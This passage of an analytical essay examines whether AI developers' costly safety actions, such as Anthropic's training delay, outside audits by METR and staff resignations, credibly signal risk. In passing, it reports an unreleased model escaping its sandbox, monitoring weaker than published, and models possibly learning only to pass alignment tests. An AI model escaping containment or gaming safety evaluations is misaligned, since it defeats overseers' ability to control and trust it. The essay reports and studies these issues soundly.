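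The decision in January may be more informative than the one in November, because Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. But restarting on time could mean either that the work went well or that the company felt it could not fall further behind.

### What the delay cost

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half of its lead. But Anthropic postponed only the pretraining run and continued its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That would be about 3 percent of a three-month lead. Lifland thinks the estimate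 is slightly too low.

The two figures measure different losses. Customers may get the next model six weeks later, so Anthropic could lose sales. But its researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January, so its capabilities fall behind by much less. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what the public gains than to what Anthropic loses. Still, if the delay hardly sets back the company's capabilities, it does little to deter a developer that only wants to look worried from doing the same.

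The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimated how much the 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). It used the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
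|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

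Gould and Bostock explain that waiting achieves fairly little because researchers can go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The table includes the last row because Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of 60 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

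The gap doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because free riding leads a company that waits alone to choose a shorter wait than it would like everyone to adopt. But even a mildly worried company could accept a 14-day wait, and one adopted "as an experiment" is easy to drop.

Investors don't seem to have treated the announcement as a heavy loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, eleven days after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some investors may have liked the delay itself, and others may have expected regulation that would also restrain competitors. The rise may also have had other causes, since the price was already moving a lot and had dipped below the offering price the week before (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Customers may see the delay differently. Hornstein's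 *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier promises to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers.

### Whether rivals could see it

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is pretraining one. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes raised this problem. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible if the company is secretly pretraining, but less so if it has called an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause, since employees might not think there was anything to expose.

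In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying promises of this kind. They could look at how Anthropic was using its chips and what it had planned for November before deciding on the delay. The original plan matters most, because the sacrifice is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done. Until an evaluator or an employee reports on this, rivals have little evidence besides Anthropic's word.

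### Whether a less worried developer would have done it

A reputation for safety can be good for business, as Amodei himself says. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this competition a "race to the top". It may well improve the industry, but it weakens the signal, as any commercial return on safety work does.

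Trent (2026), writing about the September essay in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that warnings of catastrophe are Anthropic's marketing and that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already at it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less dismissive. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite the sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

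Several facts count against the purely commercial reading. Anthropic was at the front of the race, so it didn't need a delay to catch up. Amodei also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm they cause, which is odd if he only wants to protect his company, although a large firm can bear liability more easily than a startup. RogerDearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's readers, points out that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

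These arguments are about Anthropic's motives, which the delay alone doesn't reveal. A company might wait the same six weeks because it feared disaster, because it wanted better security before somebody stole its models, or because it expected Congress to regulate the industry and hoped to influence the rules. Anthropic could easily have had all three motives.

### Who followed

The strongest visible response came before OpenAI delayed going public. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the same day that OpenAI's chief executive would match this. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also publicly supported slowing down, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*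 (Curry, 2026) reported that OpenAI then ruled out going public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

OpenAI had plenty of evidence of its own by then. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI was therefore like the informed followers at Nottingham, whose copying couldn't show that they had learned anything from the leader. Altman's explanation also had little to do with new information. He said in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) that turning to safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

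OpenAI's pause differed from Anthropic's in that OpenAI had a specific incident to report, and a rival could ask whether its own models might do the same. The pause added little to this evidence, except to show that OpenAI took it seriously.

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). They did not announce a matching delay. Their essay appeared within hours of Anthropic's announcement, so it is unlikely to be wholly a reaction to it. News reports and commentary from the first few days mention no comparable step by Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

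The companies may have stayed silent because they doubted the signal, because they believed it but decided that slowing down alone wasn't worth the sacrifice, or because they needed more than a few days to change their plans. If they slow down later, an observer couldn't attribute that to Anthropic's example, because the White House has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Every rival also saw the delay, which leaves no comparison group.

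A sacrifice might also serve as a signal to governments. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown. This would be a much larger sacrifice than six weeks of pretraining. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so convincing only American rivals would not be enough.

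### Weaknesses in cryptography that the labs won't describe

In the next case, the developers do have specific private knowledge. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

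Outsiders can't check much of this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies didn't name any affected algorithm. Official statements haven't made the danger easier to judge. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information."

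The companies could probably prove more than they have. Someone who can break a cipher can often demonstrate it by solving a test case, without explaining how. But attackers would still learn which cipher to work on.

Both companies have brought forward their plans to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which supports their account. These newer methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies had planned to finish in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. Hurrying is worth more to a company that knows the old methods are weak than to one that doesn't, as the single-crossing condition requires. However, the early migration is still a plan, and a company that markets its caution to security-conscious customers might hurry anyway.

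The government's involvement is better evidence because its experts could examine the findings, aren't competing to sell AI models, and publicly urged everyone to switch faster. This is close to the auditor's certificate in Hermalin's team. The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than separate announcements would have been, because they wrote the statement together and consulted officials on what to disclose.

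People who rely on encryption can respond without knowing the details, since the advice is to move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. Other AI developers also learn from the announcement that models can find such weaknesses and that two competitors have models good enough to do it. As in Ding's model of safety warnings, this could encourage a rival to speed up. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

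### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, check some of its private knowledge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

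They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that relied on the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The review had serious limits. It was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers couldn't find problems that the report had missed or omitted. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. When a review is published on those terms, readers can't know how many harsher ones were withheld. But Anthropic let this critical review appear without redactions, which is some evidence that it wasn't using its veto to suppress criticism.

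Later arrangements were stricter. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in mid-October Anthropic began giving a team of six from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis. The reviewers had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information.

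The November reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. We can't attribute this finding to better access, because the two reviews dealt with different risks. METR also estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals could learn this from a published figure, without having to interpret a sacrifice.

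Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside verification can yet establish how dangerous a developer's models are. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only to do well on the test. An auditor can therefore confirm that a training run has stopped much more reliably than they can confirm that it needed to stop. For now, even a developer that opens all its files may be unable to prove that a risk is severe or mild.

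### People who resign

Employees can also send signals by making sacrifices. Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic in September 2026. Trent quotes him warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

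Someone who leaves a leading AI company may give up a high salary, valuable shares and influence over what it does. The size of the loss may be unclear, because it depends on what shares the person keeps and where they can work next. A person who expects a catastrophe should find it easier to make this sacrifice than a colleague who expects AI to go well, so a resignation can be evidence of what the person believes, though it is weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

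Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 10 percent, but he stayed at the company. The two evidently disagreed less about the danger than about what to do. Someone who thinks the risk is high may stay in the hope of reducing it, so outsiders shouldn't conclude that the colleagues who remain are unconcerned.

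They should also consider how many people could have resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming alarmed enough to leave in a given year, even if the risk is mild. The chance that at least one leaves that year is then over 99 percent. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a single resignation, but twenty would be hard to explain if the risk were mild. It also matters who leaves. Robinson's job presumably gave him an unusually broad view of OpenAI's safety work, so his departure deserves more weight than a random employee's. But his complaint about the culture is evidence about how OpenAI handles risks, and only indirectly about how large they are.

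A larger group acted in July, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development deliberately, and noted that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But the number of signatures shows that, four months before Anthropic delayed its training run, worry about the speed of AI development was widespread inside these companies and not confined to a few unusually anxious people.
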